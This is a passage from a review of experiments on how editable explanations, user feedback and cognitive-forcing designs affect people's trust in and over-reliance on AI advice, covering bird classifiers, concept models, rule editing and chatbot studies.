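The difference in overall accuracy was far from significant (p = 0.75). With either version, people accepted about four in ten wrong predictions.

### When a prediction survives an edit

The average hides large differences that depend on what happened to the prediction after the edit.

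| Original prediction | After the edit | Users' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Unchanged | 90.80% |
| Right | Changed to a wrong one | 75.21% |
| Wrong | Unchanged | 52.55% |
| Wrong | Changed, but still wrong | 62.11% |
| Wrong | Changed to the right one | 65.43% |

People were more likely to accept a prediction, right or wrong, if edits left it unchanged. They accepted wrong predictions 47% of the time when edits didn't change them, and still accepted them about 35% of the time when an edit led the classifier to the right species. Edits could also do harm. When an edit changed a right prediction to a wrong one, people rejected the original prediction a quarter of the time.

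Whether an unchanged prediction is evidence depends on how often right and wrong predictions survive. If $a$ is the share of predictions that are right, $s_R$ is the share of right predictions that survive an edit and $s_W$ is the share of wrong ones that do, then Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{unchanged}) = \frac{a\,s_R}{a\,s_R + (1-a)\,s_W}.$$

The rates in the first three columns below are illustrative.

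| Predictions that are right | Right ones that survive | Wrong ones that survive | Chance of being right if unchanged | Chance of being right if changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 40% | 65% | 29% |
| 50% | 90% | 85% | 51% | 40% |
| 85% | 75% | 40% | 91% | 70% |

In the first row, an unchanged prediction is useful evidence that the AI was right. In the second, wrong predictions stay unchanged almost as often as right ones, so an unchanged prediction is almost no evidence, and any extra confidence it gives people is unwarranted. In the third, the AI is more accurate, and even a prediction that changes is more likely to have been right than wrong.

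The bird experiment was probably closest to the first row. If the published averages all cover the same decisions, they imply that about 74% of correct predictions stayed the same after edits, compared with between 28% and 47% of wrong ones. At the rates in the first row, someone who accepted every unchanged prediction and rejected every changed one would be right only 67.5% of the time, and people with static explanations did better than that without any edits. So whether a prediction changed was some evidence of whether it was correct, but checking this was a poor substitute for looking at the bird.

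We also can't conclude that an unchanged prediction caused people to accept more errors. A wrong prediction is probably more likely to stay the same after edits when two species look very similar, and people would find those photographs hard to judge anyway. People who already doubted a prediction may also have kept editing until it changed. To test whether harder photographs explain the errors, researchers could apply one fixed set of edits to every photograph, without showing anyone the results, and then see whether people with static explanations also do worse on the wrong predictions that didn't change.

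### Why the edits may not have helped

Nguyen and colleagues suggest two reasons for the null result. Most of the birds were clearly visible in the centre of the photograph, so the classifier was already using suitable patches and users had little to correct. They expect edits to help more with cluttered scenes. The classifier also had weaknesses that no choice of patches could fix. For example, it could not predict a species that did not appear in the 50 photographs it had retrieved.

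Users may also struggle to interpret what they see after an edit. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) studied several kinds of interactive explanation for image classifiers, including one that let people edit a picture of a bird. It reports that people valued being able to explore, but were confused when several edits happened at once because they could not tell which one had changed the prediction. Someone who adds the beak and removes the background in one step has the same difficulty.

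The experiment was also too small to rule out a modest benefit. If we treat the 70 sets of 20 decisions (28 with static explanations and 42 with editable ones) as independent, the published averages and standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval for the effect on accuracy of roughly −5 to +6 percentage points. For accuracy on wrong predictions, the interval is about −9 to +8. The true uncertainty is larger because the sets came from only 18 people. The participants were machine-learning experts, who may use such a tool differently from birdwatchers or the general public.

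### Correcting the features behind a prediction

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, in which people could check features with names they understood, called concepts. These are easier to check than a selection of patches. The model first detects the concepts and then predicts from them alone. To tell two species of sparrow apart, for instance, it looked for six features, such as a striped chest and a white throat. If it missed the stripes, the user could click on "striped chest" and see whether the predicted species changed.

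In one study, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent. In the other, 342 people identified sparrows. Each person judged ten cases, and the AI was right about eight of them. The researchers assigned people to one of four versions, with these results for accuracy:

| | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 76% | 73% |
| AI's label alone | 81% | 79% |
| Label and static concepts | 83% | 82% |
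| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

The ability to edit made no significant difference compared with static concepts in either study. Static concepts did reduce over-reliance on wrong advice about emails, from 45% with the label alone to 32% (accuracy rose from 55% to 68%, p = .047). There was no such effect for sparrows. Each person saw only two pieces of wrong advice, however, so the studies could have missed a moderate effect on over-reliance.

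Careless edits are unlikely to explain this null result. In the sparrow study, people changed 33% of the features the AI had got wrong and only 5% of those it had got right. For emails, where features such as "operational tone" are more subjective, the figures were 22% and 9%.

About a third of the people who could edit never did, which was part of the problem. When Bogani and colleagues excluded these people from the analysis of the sparrow study, accuracy with editable concepts rose to 86%, significantly higher than with the label alone (p = .049) but not significantly higher than with static concepts (p = .71). They conclude that edits help when the task feels difficult, the features are easy to see and people use the tool.

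That conclusion is shaky, because people who choose to edit may be more motivated. Bogani and colleagues reply that leaving out the non-editors did not produce a comparable improvement in the email study. But it still raised the odds of a correct answer, relative to people who had no AI, from 1.65 to 2.04 times as high for emails, compared with a rise from 1.98 to 2.69 times as high for sparrows. So motivation could well explain much of the apparent benefit.

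The AI was also fairly weak for 2026. It used pretrained image and text models from around 2020 and 2021, and it classified only 81.4% of the sparrows in its full test set correctly. Even so, this experiment is better evidence than the patch experiment, because it had far more participants and included a group that saw the label alone.

### More agreement without more accuracy

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) tested similar models in two settings. In one, 104 people played blackjack while an AI suggested moves. In the other, 12 people with expertise in dermatology diagnosed skin conditions from ten images. Users who could edit had a slider for each feature, such as whether the player held an ace worth 11.

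The blackjack players agreed with the AI on 86.7% of the moves where they had made edits and 77.1% of other moves. Yet players who made edits were not significantly more accurate than those who didn't. Furby and colleagues see this as a sign that editing can lead people to trust the AI too much. Only 23 of the 52 players who could edit did so, which again makes it hard to separate the effect of editing from differences between people who choose to edit and people who don't.

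In the skin study, people agreed with the AI's first answer on 65.6% of the images where they made edits and 81.8% of the rest. The AI was right on about 70% of the images, so Furby and colleagues argue that edits helped people match their trust to the AI's accuracy. A simpler explanation is that people made edits when they already disagreed with the AI. People can also agree with the AI about as often as it is right without agreeing in the cases where it is right. People who made edits were about as accurate (78.6%) as those who didn't (78.0%).

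An unchanged answer can be weak evidence that the AI is right. Only 14 of 93 edits in the skin study and 29 of 243 in the blackjack study changed the AI's answer, so a user should expect the answer to stay the same whether the AI is right or wrong. Some of these edits were small adjustments and therefore not a severe test.

Furby and colleagues also found that people's edits often improved the accuracy of the features but not of the AI's predictions. They suggest that the models weighted the features differently than people would. A user can therefore correct a real mistake and still receive wrong advice, which may look better supported because the features beside it are now right.

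### Rewriting the model's rules

The edits described so far apply to one case at a time. *Editable XAI* describes CoExplain, a system that lets people rewrite the rules a model applies to every case. The rules form a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction. Users can read the tree, write their own, or ask the AI to improve what they wrote.

To make this possible, CoExplain translates the tree into a neural network. Take the invented rule "if someone is at least 30 and works at least 36 hours a week, predict a high income". One unit in the network outputs a number $p$ close to 1 if the person is at least 30 and close to 0 if not. Another outputs $q$ in the same way for working hours. The next layer combines them with

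$$\max(0,\; p+q-1),$$

which is 1 only if both conditions hold. If several branches of the tree lead to the same prediction, the network adds up their outputs and caps the total at 1.

The thresholds 30 and 36 are now ordinary numbers in the network, so training on data can adjust them, perhaps changing 30 to 28. Users can limit the AI to adjustments of this kind or let it rearrange the whole tree. To keep the result close to what the user wrote, training minimises

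$$L = L_{\text{data}} + \lambda_b L_{\text{behaviour}} + \lambda_t L_{\text{structure}}.$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions on the training data, the second penalises predictions that differ from those of the user's tree, and the third penalises changes to the tree's structure. Users set the weights $\lambda_b$ and $\lambda_t$ with sliders. Finally, CoExplain trains a new tree to copy the network's predictions, so the user can read the result. In the experiment, these trees made the same predictions as the networks in about 97% of cases.

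The researchers tested the system with 43 people from a university on three tasks: predicting incomes, house prices and heart disease. They created a mismatch between the people and the AI. For house prices, for example, they split the data into houses over and under 50 years old, gave people a guideline rule based on one part and trained the AI on the other. Fifteen people could only read the AI's rules, 14 could edit them alone, and 14 could edit them with the AI's help. Everyone then predicted the AI's answers for 20 cases per task, first without seeing the rules and then with them.

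| | Read only | Edit alone | Edit with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer predicted correctly: income | 77.1% | 87.5% | 91.9% |
| AI's answer predicted correctly: house prices | 61.9% | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| AI's answer predicted correctly: heart disease | 74.4% | 92.8% | 93.9% |
| AI's accuracy on the kind of data it was trained on | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| AI's accuracy on the kind of data behind the guideline | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
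| Average editing time | None | 7.2 minutes | 3.4 minutes |

When the rules were on screen (the first three rows), both editing groups predicted the AI's answers much better than the group that could only read. The effect sizes (Cohen's d, the difference between groups in standard deviations) ranged from 0.87 to 2.01, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large.

The researchers attribute this to the generation effect, but the groups were predicting different models. People who edited were predicting a model that now followed rules they had written or approved, while the others were predicting one trained on data that conflicted with their guideline. Editing may have made the model more like the user without teaching the user much about the original model. A fairer comparison would give each reader the rules that another person had edited, so that the reader and the editor were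 predicting the same model.

Editing also made the AI less accurate on the kind of data it was trained on, by 19 percentage points when people worked alone and by nine when the AI helped. The edited models did better on the kind of data behind the guideline, although the overall effect of the interface there was not significant. That improvement is weak evidence of people's own knowledge, because the researchers had given them the guideline, which suited those cases. The trees of people who edited alone differed from the guideline by only about three changes on average.

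An earlier study, in which 14 people thought aloud while building rules, helps explain the loss of accuracy. Most preferred rules that made sense to them over the more accurate guideline rules. One participant said, "the more I focused on accuracy, like, the less I used logic". Still, they often wanted advice on where to set a threshold, and participants in the main experiment accepted about 90% of the changes the AI proposed.

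### Predicting an AI and catching its mistakes

The bird experiment found no benefit from edits and the CoExplain experiment found large benefits, but they measured different things. Nguyen and colleagues measured whether people could tell right predictions from wrong ones. The CoExplain researchers measured whether people could predict the AI's answer, and how closely the AI's rules matched the guideline. Nobody in the CoExplain experiment used the AI's advice to make a decision, so the results don't show whether over-reliance rose or fell.

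A person can predict an AI very well and still catch few or none of its mistakes. Suppose someone working alone gets 70 of 100 cases right, then edits an AI until it gives exactly the same answers they do. They can now predict the AI perfectly, but they will catch none of its 30 mistakes because they make the same ones, so its advice can't improve their decisions. An equally accurate AI that made different mistakes would be harder to predict, but each disagreement would give the person a reason to recheck the case.

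Rule editing could still help when an expert knows something the training data lacks. If the expert is right, correcting the model could improve its advice on later cases.

*Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) reports large randomised experiments on three tasks. Interactive explanations made the AI seem more useful but improved performance only to a limited extent. They may also reinforce people's biases, according to the paper.

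Researchers have begun to apply the same idea to large language models. *Interactive Reasoning* (2025) presents a system that turns a model's written reasoning into a tree whose steps users can edit before the model gives its final answer. Sixteen people reported more control over the reasoning and more awareness of its assumptions than with a simpler interface that also allowed edits. These ratings don't show whether people who edit a model's reasoning get better at rejecting its wrong answers.

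## How giving feedback changes trust in the AI

People who can edit an AI's output often feel more in control of it, which could increase their trust, but correcting the AI also draws their attention to its mistakes, which could reduce that trust. Experiments have found effects in both directions. In the film-review study, people who gave their own input rated the AI as more useful. In an experiment with a face detector, people who corrected the system trusted it less.

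### Adjusting a forecast

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can change its output. Participants predicted American high-school students' percentiles on a maths test from nine facts about each student. A statistical model could make the predictions instead, and participants knew it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. More accurate predictions earned a bigger bonus.

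The first study had 288 participants. Most had to choose between using the model for all 20 predictions and using only their own. When they couldn't change the model's predictions, 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each one by up to 10 percentiles, 76% did, and when they could overrule 10 of the 20, 73% did.

In a second study with 816 people, 47% chose a model they couldn't adjust. The share rose to 71% when they could move its predictions by up to 10 percentiles, and was similar with limits of 5 (71%) and 2 (68%). People wanted some control, but very little seemed to be enough.

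Participants who could adjust the model also made better predictions, but not because they knew when it was wrong. In a third study, 818 people used the model for one round, learned their average error, and then chose a method for a second round.

| Method chosen for the second round | Average error (percentiles) |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 18.2 |
| Model, adjusted by up to 10 percentiles | 17.9 |
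| Model, adjusted freely | 20.3 |
| Own predictions | 24.5 |

People picked their own method, so the groups may differ in other ways. Still, people who made small adjustments did not do significantly better or worse than the model alone, and people who adjusted freely did worse. The option to adjust helped because it led people to stay close to a model that outperformed them.

Being able to adjust the model also improved people's opinion of it. In the second round, 30% of those who had been able to adjust it in the first chose to use it without any changes, compared with 12% of those who had not. This comparison is imperfect because people who couldn't adjust the model made no predictions of their own in the first round, so they had no evidence of their own errors. Control also appeals to people when the predictions come from another person. In a further study, the option to adjust raised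 the share of people who chose another person's predictions from 21% to 41%, and the share who chose an algorithm's from 46% to 69%.

### Correcting a face detector

Honeycutt and colleagues' 2020 face-detector experiment, in which some people corrected the boxes and others only judged them, had the opposite result. The researchers told the people who corrected boxes that the system would learn from their corrections, and made them wait 45 seconds between the three rounds of photographs while it supposedly learned. In fact, the researchers had drawn all the boxes in advance. Everyone saw 18 errors in 90 photographs, whether the system's preset accuracy rose, fell or stayed constant.

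In a study by Honeycutt and colleagues, people who made corrections trusted the system less and thought it less accurate (p < 0.01 for each), regardless of how its accuracy changed. The researchers had expected corrections to raise trust when the system seemed to improve and to lower it otherwise. The study measured trust by agreement with three statements, such as "The system performs reliably". The test statistic implies that the two groups differed by about 0.45 standard deviations, a moderate effect.

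Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that making corrections made the system's errors more memorable. Fixing a wrong box takes more time and effort than confirming a correct one. But people who made corrections had also heard that the system was learning, so disappointment with its progress could have contributed to their lower trust.

The two sets of results don't directly contradict each other, because the experiments differed in several ways. Dietvorst and colleagues mainly measured which method people chose, while Honeycutt and colleagues measured what people thought of the system. People who adjusted forecasts could choose when to do so, and each change could immediately affect their bonus. People who corrected boxes had to fix every error, hoping the system would improve later. A box around a tree is also an obvious mistake, but nobody can tell that a forecast is wrong until the true score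 appears.

### Fake updates and what they can separate

In their 2026 paper, Honeycutt and colleagues tested the effect of making corrections separately from the effect of believing that the system was learning. In their expanded face experiment, some of the 107 participants corrected the boxes and others only judged them. The researchers told some people in each group that the system would learn from their responses. The system was right on 80% of the photographs in every round.

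The researchers again faked the updates so that everyone would see the same output. If corrections had really improved the system, people who made them would have ended up with a better one, and the researchers couldn't have told whether those people liked giving feedback or liked the improvement. The deception worked only moderately well, since people who had heard about the updates rated the statement that the system used their feedback correctly 4.71 out of 7 on average. Faking the updates also makes the results harder to apply to real systems, where users may see their corrections take effect.

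The belief that the system was learning had no significant effect on any measure. People who corrected boxes thought the system had changed more for the worse than people who only judged them did, and this was the only significant effect of making corrections. In all four groups, estimates of the system's accuracy fell between the first round and the third, although its accuracy never changed.

According to the paper's abstract, feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy when there was an objectively correct answer, but in the expanded experiment it had no significant effect on either. The result for perceived accuracy was borderline, with a reported p-value of 0.050 (the published test statistic implies about 0.057). The significant effect on trust comes from the 2020 experiment.

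The newer result doesn't refute the older one, because an experiment with 107 people would detect an effect on trust as large as the one in 2020 only about 60% of the time. The newer experiment also isn't an independent repeat, since two of its four groups consist of participants from 2020. The evidence that corrections lower trust therefore comes mainly from one experiment, which combined corrections with a promise that the system would learn.

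### Editing words instead of boxes

Honeycutt and colleagues then ran two experiments, the first with 144 crowdworkers and the second with 94 computing students. Both used their classifier of history and computer science textbooks, which also listed its top five words. To give people something to correct, they trained the classifier on only the first 70% of each book and made it treat "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture" as signs of history rather than computer science.

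One group corrected the classifier's labels and rated its words. A second group did the same and also edited the list of words. Both groups were told that the classifier would learn from them. A third group was told only that researchers would review their answers later.

The type of feedback made no significant difference to any of the three opinions measured.

| | Crowdworkers | Students |
|---|---|---|
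| Estimated accuracy | p = 0.39 | p = 0.42 |
| Perceived relevance of the five words | p = 0.62 | p = 0.43 |
| Trust | p = 0.43 | p = 0.23 |

Yet every group thought the classifier was becoming more accurate, although it was right 80% of the time in each round. The crowdworkers all saw the passages in the same order, so the later ones may have looked more convincing by chance. But the students saw them in varied orders and still perceived an improvement, though a smaller one. The group that was told nothing about the classifier learning also perceived an improvement, so the fake updates can't be the whole explanation. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people gradually adapted their thinking to the system's. If so, people may come to accept a system's reasoning simply by spending time with it, even if its advice gets no more reliable.

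These experiments provide little evidence about the effect of critique itself, because all three groups, including the one that supposedly gave no feedback, judged the classifier's labels and rated the relevance of its words. The groups differed in whether they edited the list and in what they believed would happen to their answers. A group that only read the highlights would have been a better comparison.

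### Does subjectivity explain the difference?

Honeycutt and colleagues propose that the effect of feedback depends on whether the feedback is a matter of opinion. Each time people correct a box around a face, they are fixing an obvious mistake, which reminds them that the system is faulty. Choosing the five most relevant words instead brings the system closer to their own judgment, which may feel like having influence. This could also help explain why Dietvorst and colleagues found that people responded so positively to adjustable forecasts.

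The idea is plausible, but Honeycutt and colleagues acknowledge that no single experiment varied subjectivity. The face and text experiments also differed in the material, the number of cases and the information on the screen. The words in the text experiments explained the prediction, while the boxes in the face experiments were the prediction itself, with no explanation of why the system had drawn them. An explanation could make errors easier to forgive whether or not people's feedback is subjective.

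The difference to explain is also smaller than the paper suggests, because neither the expanded face experiment nor the text experiments found a significant effect on trust. The contrast between a borderline result in one experiment and a null result in another is weak evidence for a theory.

A better test would use the same passages and classifier for everyone. One group could correct highlights that are supposed to mark every date, a task with definite answers, while another group chooses the words most relevant to the subject. If subjectivity matters, the first group should end up trusting the classifier less than the second, as long as both groups make about the same number of changes.

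### Feedback with and without an explanation

*No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) varied explanations and feedback separately in two experiments with 180 people each. Participants reviewed a classifier's labels for 20 emails about hockey or baseball. Half saw the classifier's three most influential words highlighted. Some participants gave no feedback, some confirmed or corrected the label, and others supplied three words they thought the classifier should use.

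The first experiment used a weak classifier (trained on 16 emails, 76.5% accurate), and the second used a strong one (trained on 200 emails, 94.4% accurate). Participants who gave feedback knew that the classifier wouldn't learn from it until they had reviewed all the emails.

| | Weak classifier | Strong classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Frustration | Higher with explanations, lower with feedback | No significant effect |
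| Trust | Lower with explanations, higher with feedback | Depended on the combination |
| Perceived accuracy | Lower when people supplied words than with no feedback | No significant effect |
| Expected improvement | Higher when people supplied words than with no feedback | Higher when people supplied words than with label feedback or none |

With the weak classifier, people were most frustrated when they saw explanations but couldn't give feedback. However, explanations raised frustration by about as much when people could give feedback, and people's comments were mostly about the classifier's poor quality. This seems to count against Smith-Renner and colleagues' prediction that people would be annoyed to see flaws they couldn't fix. With the strong classifier, people who supplied words without seeing an explanation trusted it less than people who neither supplied words nor saw an explanation.

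The results for the weak classifier also fit poorly with the subjectivity theory. Choosing relevant words is a matter of opinion, yet compared with people who gave no feedback, those who chose words thought the classifier was less accurate. They also trusted it more, so perceived accuracy, which Honeycutt and colleagues treat as an indirect measure of trust, can move in the opposite direction from trust.

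Many people expected the classifier to improve without any help. Among those who had given the weak classifier no feedback, 53% thought it would now correctly label an email it had previously got wrong. Some believed it would learn from its own mistakes. Explanations didn't significantly change how much improvement people expected.

People who did give feedback had more reason to expect the classifier to improve. When Smith-Renner and colleagues applied the feedback after the experiment, the suggested words raised the weak classifier's accuracy to 86.2% on average, and the corrected labels to 83.6%. The strong classifier gained only 1.4 percentage points from the words and 0.7 from the labels, too little to justify expecting a large improvement.

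### More trust is not better judgment

People who gave the weak classifier feedback trusted it more before it had learned anything from them, while it was still wrong on a quarter of the emails they saw. Higher trust could lead someone to accept its good advice, its bad advice or both, and none of these trust ratings can distinguish between those outcomes. Neither Smith-Renner and colleagues nor Honeycutt and colleagues measured which happened. Their tasks were also too easy to reveal much about reliance, since most people could see for themselves whether a box contained a face or an email was about hockey.

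Trust improves decisions in two ways. People can change how much they trust all advice, or they can become better at telling right advice from wrong. The table shows the effect of each change for someone who chooses between two possible answers and normally follows 80% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice.

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Correct decisions if the AI is right 80% of the time | Correct decisions if the AI is right 50% of the time |
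|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 50% | 74% | 65% |
| More trust in all advice | 90% | 60% | 80% | 65% |
| Less trust in all advice | 70% | 40% | 68% | 65% |
| Better judgment of each case | 85% | 35% | 81% | 75% |

If a change in trust raises both rates of following advice by the same amount $t$, and $a$ is the share of advice that is right, then accuracy changes by

$$(2a-1)\,t.$$

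More trust therefore helps when the AI is usually right, even though it also increases over-reliance. It makes no difference when half the advice is wrong, and it does harm when most of the advice is wrong. People in the study by Dietvorst and colleagues did better for a similar reason: they relied more on a model that was usually more accurate than they were. Better judgment of each case helps at any of these levels of accuracy, but a questionnaire about trust can't detect it.

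*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) used the same maths-score task in a later experiment to test both people's willingness to use a statistical model and how well they adjusted predictions. The 292 participants chose between the model's predictions and another person's, which were equally accurate. When they had to accept the prediction as it stood, they chose the model 66% of the time. When they could adjust it, this rose by seven percentage points. But people were less likely to adjust the predictions with the largest errors, and when they did, they tended to change them by less. Overall, their adjustments made the predictions less accurate.

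This is probably because they had the same nine facts as the model. Those facts would not reveal that a student with an average profile had an exceptional score, so people could make adjustments but lacked the knowledge to make them well.

People may follow an AI even when they have good reason to distrust it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had 123 students discuss five reasoning questions with a chatbot running on GPT-4.5, a 2025 OpenAI model. The students didn't correct the chatbot, but they learned the right answer after each conversation. For one group, the chatbot argued for the wrong answer on the first four questions. These students later rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them adopted its answer to the fifth question.

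The students had felt unsure about that question, so they had little besides the chatbot's argument to rely on. The chatbot always argued against their first answer and was right about half the time. Across all groups, students adopted its answer 76% of the time when it was right and 82% when it was wrong, which was not a significant difference.

In another of the experiments, the chatbot argued for the wrong answer to the last question, which students had already answered correctly and with great confidence. Among students who had learned the right answer after each earlier conversation, 67% gave in if the chatbot had always been right before, compared with 21% if it had always been wrong. Their trust reflected the chatbot's record quite well, but a good record also made them more likely to abandon a correct answer.

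## Other ways to make people examine AI advice

An AI with a good record can lead people to abandon correct answers, so designers look for ways to make people think about each case, however much they trust the AI. Critiquing highlights is one way, but it takes a lot of work.

Most of the simpler methods are forms of cognitive forcing, which means interrupting a quick, intuitive decision so that the person has to think harder. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos proposed it for AI advice in 2021. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, say it reduces over-reliance, and Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, add that it takes people more effort.

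### Forcing people to stop and think

| Method | What the user does | What the user examines |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding first | Answers alone before seeing the advice | The case |
| Waiting | Spends a minimum time before answering | Whatever they choose to look at |
| Answering questions | Thinks about questions on details of the case | The details the questions mention |
| Rating confidence | Estimates how likely they and the AI are to be right | Their own ability and the AI's |
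| Critiquing highlights | Accepts or rejects each marked word | The AI's reasons |

Of these methods, only critique directs people to the AI's reasons. This may be a disadvantage, because the right answer depends on the case itself. People who decide before seeing the AI's advice notice at once when it disagrees with them, but people who are asked to judge ten highlighted words may never form their own answer.

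Deciding before seeing the AI's advice doesn't prevent over-reliance, though. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) showed 108 people 20 pairs of meal photographs and asked which meal would better keep blood sugar stable in someone with type 2 diabetes. People chose alone, then again after seeing the AI's choice, and a third time with one of six kinds of support. The AI was right 77.5% of the time.

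When people had first chosen the right meal on their own and the AI was wrong, they switched to the wrong meal in 94 of 203 cases (46%). When they had first chosen the wrong meal and the AI was right, they switched to the right one in 200 of 481 cases (42%). So people gave up their own answer about as readily for bad advice as for good. Since everyone decided before seeing the advice, the experiment can't show how much worse they would have done without that step.

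The six kinds of support, with 18 people each, were a written explanation, photographs with the foods labelled, confidence levels for the AI and the user, a form for users to enter their own estimates of both levels, questions from the AI about how parts of each meal would affect blood sugar, and a chart of the AI's and the user's past results.

Chen and colleagues report conflicting results for the questions. In one place they write that the questions made people significantly better at following right advice and rejecting wrong advice, and in another that the questions made people worse at this but improved their accuracy. The reported change in accuracy was not significant (p = 0.302). In the text, they also attribute a significant fall in trust to the questions, but in the results table they attribute it to the chart.

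Participants' comments suggest how questions could help. Two people noticed that the AI had mentioned pizza when there was none on the plate, and one of them said this influenced their choice. A question about pizza implies that there is pizza, which anyone can check against the photograph. With a highlighted word in a film review, the user can only argue about its importance, because the word is certainly there.

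Entering confidence estimates, the support most like giving a critique, did not significantly change accuracy (p = 0.674). Seeing confidence levels improved accuracy (p = 0.004), and Chen and colleagues report better reliance too. But OpenAI's GPT-4o, which estimated each user's chance of being right, had the correct answer in its instructions, so the display may have contained a hint that no real system could give. The groups were also so small that the experiment could reliably detect only large effects.

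### Asking the AI to explain itself

People can also examine advice by asking the AI about it. In a study of this by He and colleagues, 306 people judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. They all decided alone before seeing the AI's advice, which was right 70% of the time.

One group saw only the advice. The others could choose among five kinds of explanation, such as which features mattered most or the smallest change to the application that would reverse the prediction. A dashboard offered these explanations under separate tabs, and a scripted chat offered them through buttons. In another version, GPT-4 ran the chat and people could type any question.

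Another method was a scripted chat that used people's own reasons. Before seeing the AI's advice, people named the three features that had most influenced their decision. The chat then steered them towards explanations of those features and showed them how their choices compared with the AI's.

| | Advice alone | Dashboard | Scripted chat | Scripted chat with own reasons | GPT-4 chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
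| Switched from a wrong answer to right advice | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Kept a right answer against wrong advice | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
| Correct decisions | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Average time | 22 min | 34 min | 52 min | 45 min | 62 min |

All four explanation groups were significantly worse at keeping right answers than the advice-only group, and the GPT-4 group was also significantly worse than the dashboard group. Only the scripted chat without people's own reasons significantly increased switches to right advice. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.059), even though people who talked to GPT-4 spent almost three times as long on the study.

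He and colleagues report slightly better understanding and slightly higher trust with the scripted chat than with the dashboard, but neither difference was statistically significant. They also compared the three features each person considered most important with those that most influenced the AI's advice. The match was significantly worse in the GPT-4 group than in the other explanation groups.

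The researchers suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people who read a plausible explanation believe they understand more than they do. That would fit the results, but the experiment did not measure the illusion directly. Each person also saw only three pieces of wrong advice, so the percentages for individuals are very rough.

The chat that used people's own reasons is the most relevant to critique because it explicitly contrasted those reasons with the AI's. Chen, Feng and colleagues argued that people need this contrast. But the chat did no better than the ordinary scripted chat on trust or appropriate reliance, which is some evidence that contrast alone is not enough.

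### Agreeing or disagreeing with written reasons

People in the loan experiment explored the AI's reasons but did not have to judge them. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Text to Trust*, came closer to critique by asking people to agree or disagree with reasons written by GPT-4. Participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 or whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. A conventional model gave advice that was right 76% of the time on income and 62% on reoffending. GPT-4 wrote a short comment on how each feature might have contributed to that advice.

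One group saw the advice alone, another read all the comments at once, and a third received the comments one at a time in random order and pressed "agree" or "disagree" after each. Across 284 people, the groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance on either task. The experiment could have missed a moderate effect, because each group had only 40 to 61 people per task.

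Li and colleagues then built a system that chose which comment to show next. They used data from the first experiment to train a model of how each comment, and a person's response to it, affects that person's decision. For each case, the system set a target decision by combining the AI's advice with a prediction of what people would decide alone. The combination was generally more accurate than either.

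In simplified form, the system scores each comment $r$ by how much it should raise the chance of the target decision:

$$U(r) = \log \frac{\tfrac12 P(\text{target} \mid r, \text{agree}) + \tfrac12 P(\text{target} \mid r, \text{disagree})}{P(\text{target} \mid \text{before } r)}$$

The halves are there because the system treats agreement and disagreement as equally likely. Suppose someone has a 40% chance of making the target decision, and a comment would raise that chance to 70% if they agreed with the comment and leave it at 40% if they disagreed. The average is 55%, so the score is log(0.55/0.40), or about 0.32. A positive score means the comment should help. The system also takes into account which comments it could show afterwards, and stops when none of the remaining comments is likely to help.

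A second experiment, with 844 people across the two tasks, compared this system with several alternatives. People over-relied on the AI significantly less with this system than with the advice alone (p = 0.028 for income and p = 0.002 for reoffending) or with comments in random order (p = 0.011 and p = 0.013). Under-reliance did not differ significantly in either comparison. Accuracy was higher with this system than with randomly ordered comments on both tasks, but higher than with the advice alone only on the income task.

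People also read fewer comments, about three per income case compared with nearly five when the comments were in random order. This can't fully explain the gain in accuracy, because people still made more accurate decisions with the system in a further experiment that gave every group about the same number of comments.

The system's choice of comments explains more of the improvement. On the income task, 51% of the comments it chose supported the AI's advice when the advice was right, compared with 21% when it was wrong, so people who received bad advice mostly read arguments against it. The improvement probably came from the system's estimate of when the AI was wrong, which people who critique highlights on their own don't have.

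Everyone's "agree" and "disagree" answers influenced which comment came next. Because there was no comparison group whose answers the system ignored, we can't tell whether people's critiques contributed anything. Li and colleagues also warn that the method would work for someone who set a harmful target.

### Written explanations can make advice more persuasive

The 2025 tutoring study found that written reasoning made people more likely to follow advice whether it was right or wrong. Experiments with other tasks and newer models have mostly had similar results.

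In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people eight obscure general-knowledge questions and showed them answers generated with GPT-4o. Half of the answers were wrong, and some came with a paragraph of explanation. Mishra and colleagues asked 240 people whether the prices of 16 used cars were reasonable and gave them advice from GPT-5.1 that was right 75% of the time.

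| | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues: answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Kim and colleagues: with explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Mishra and colleagues: without explanation | 69.9% | 60.0% |
| Mishra and colleagues: with explanation | 74.6% | 62.3% |

For the general-knowledge experiment, Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people had got wrong in a pilot test, which gave wrong answers an unusual advantage.

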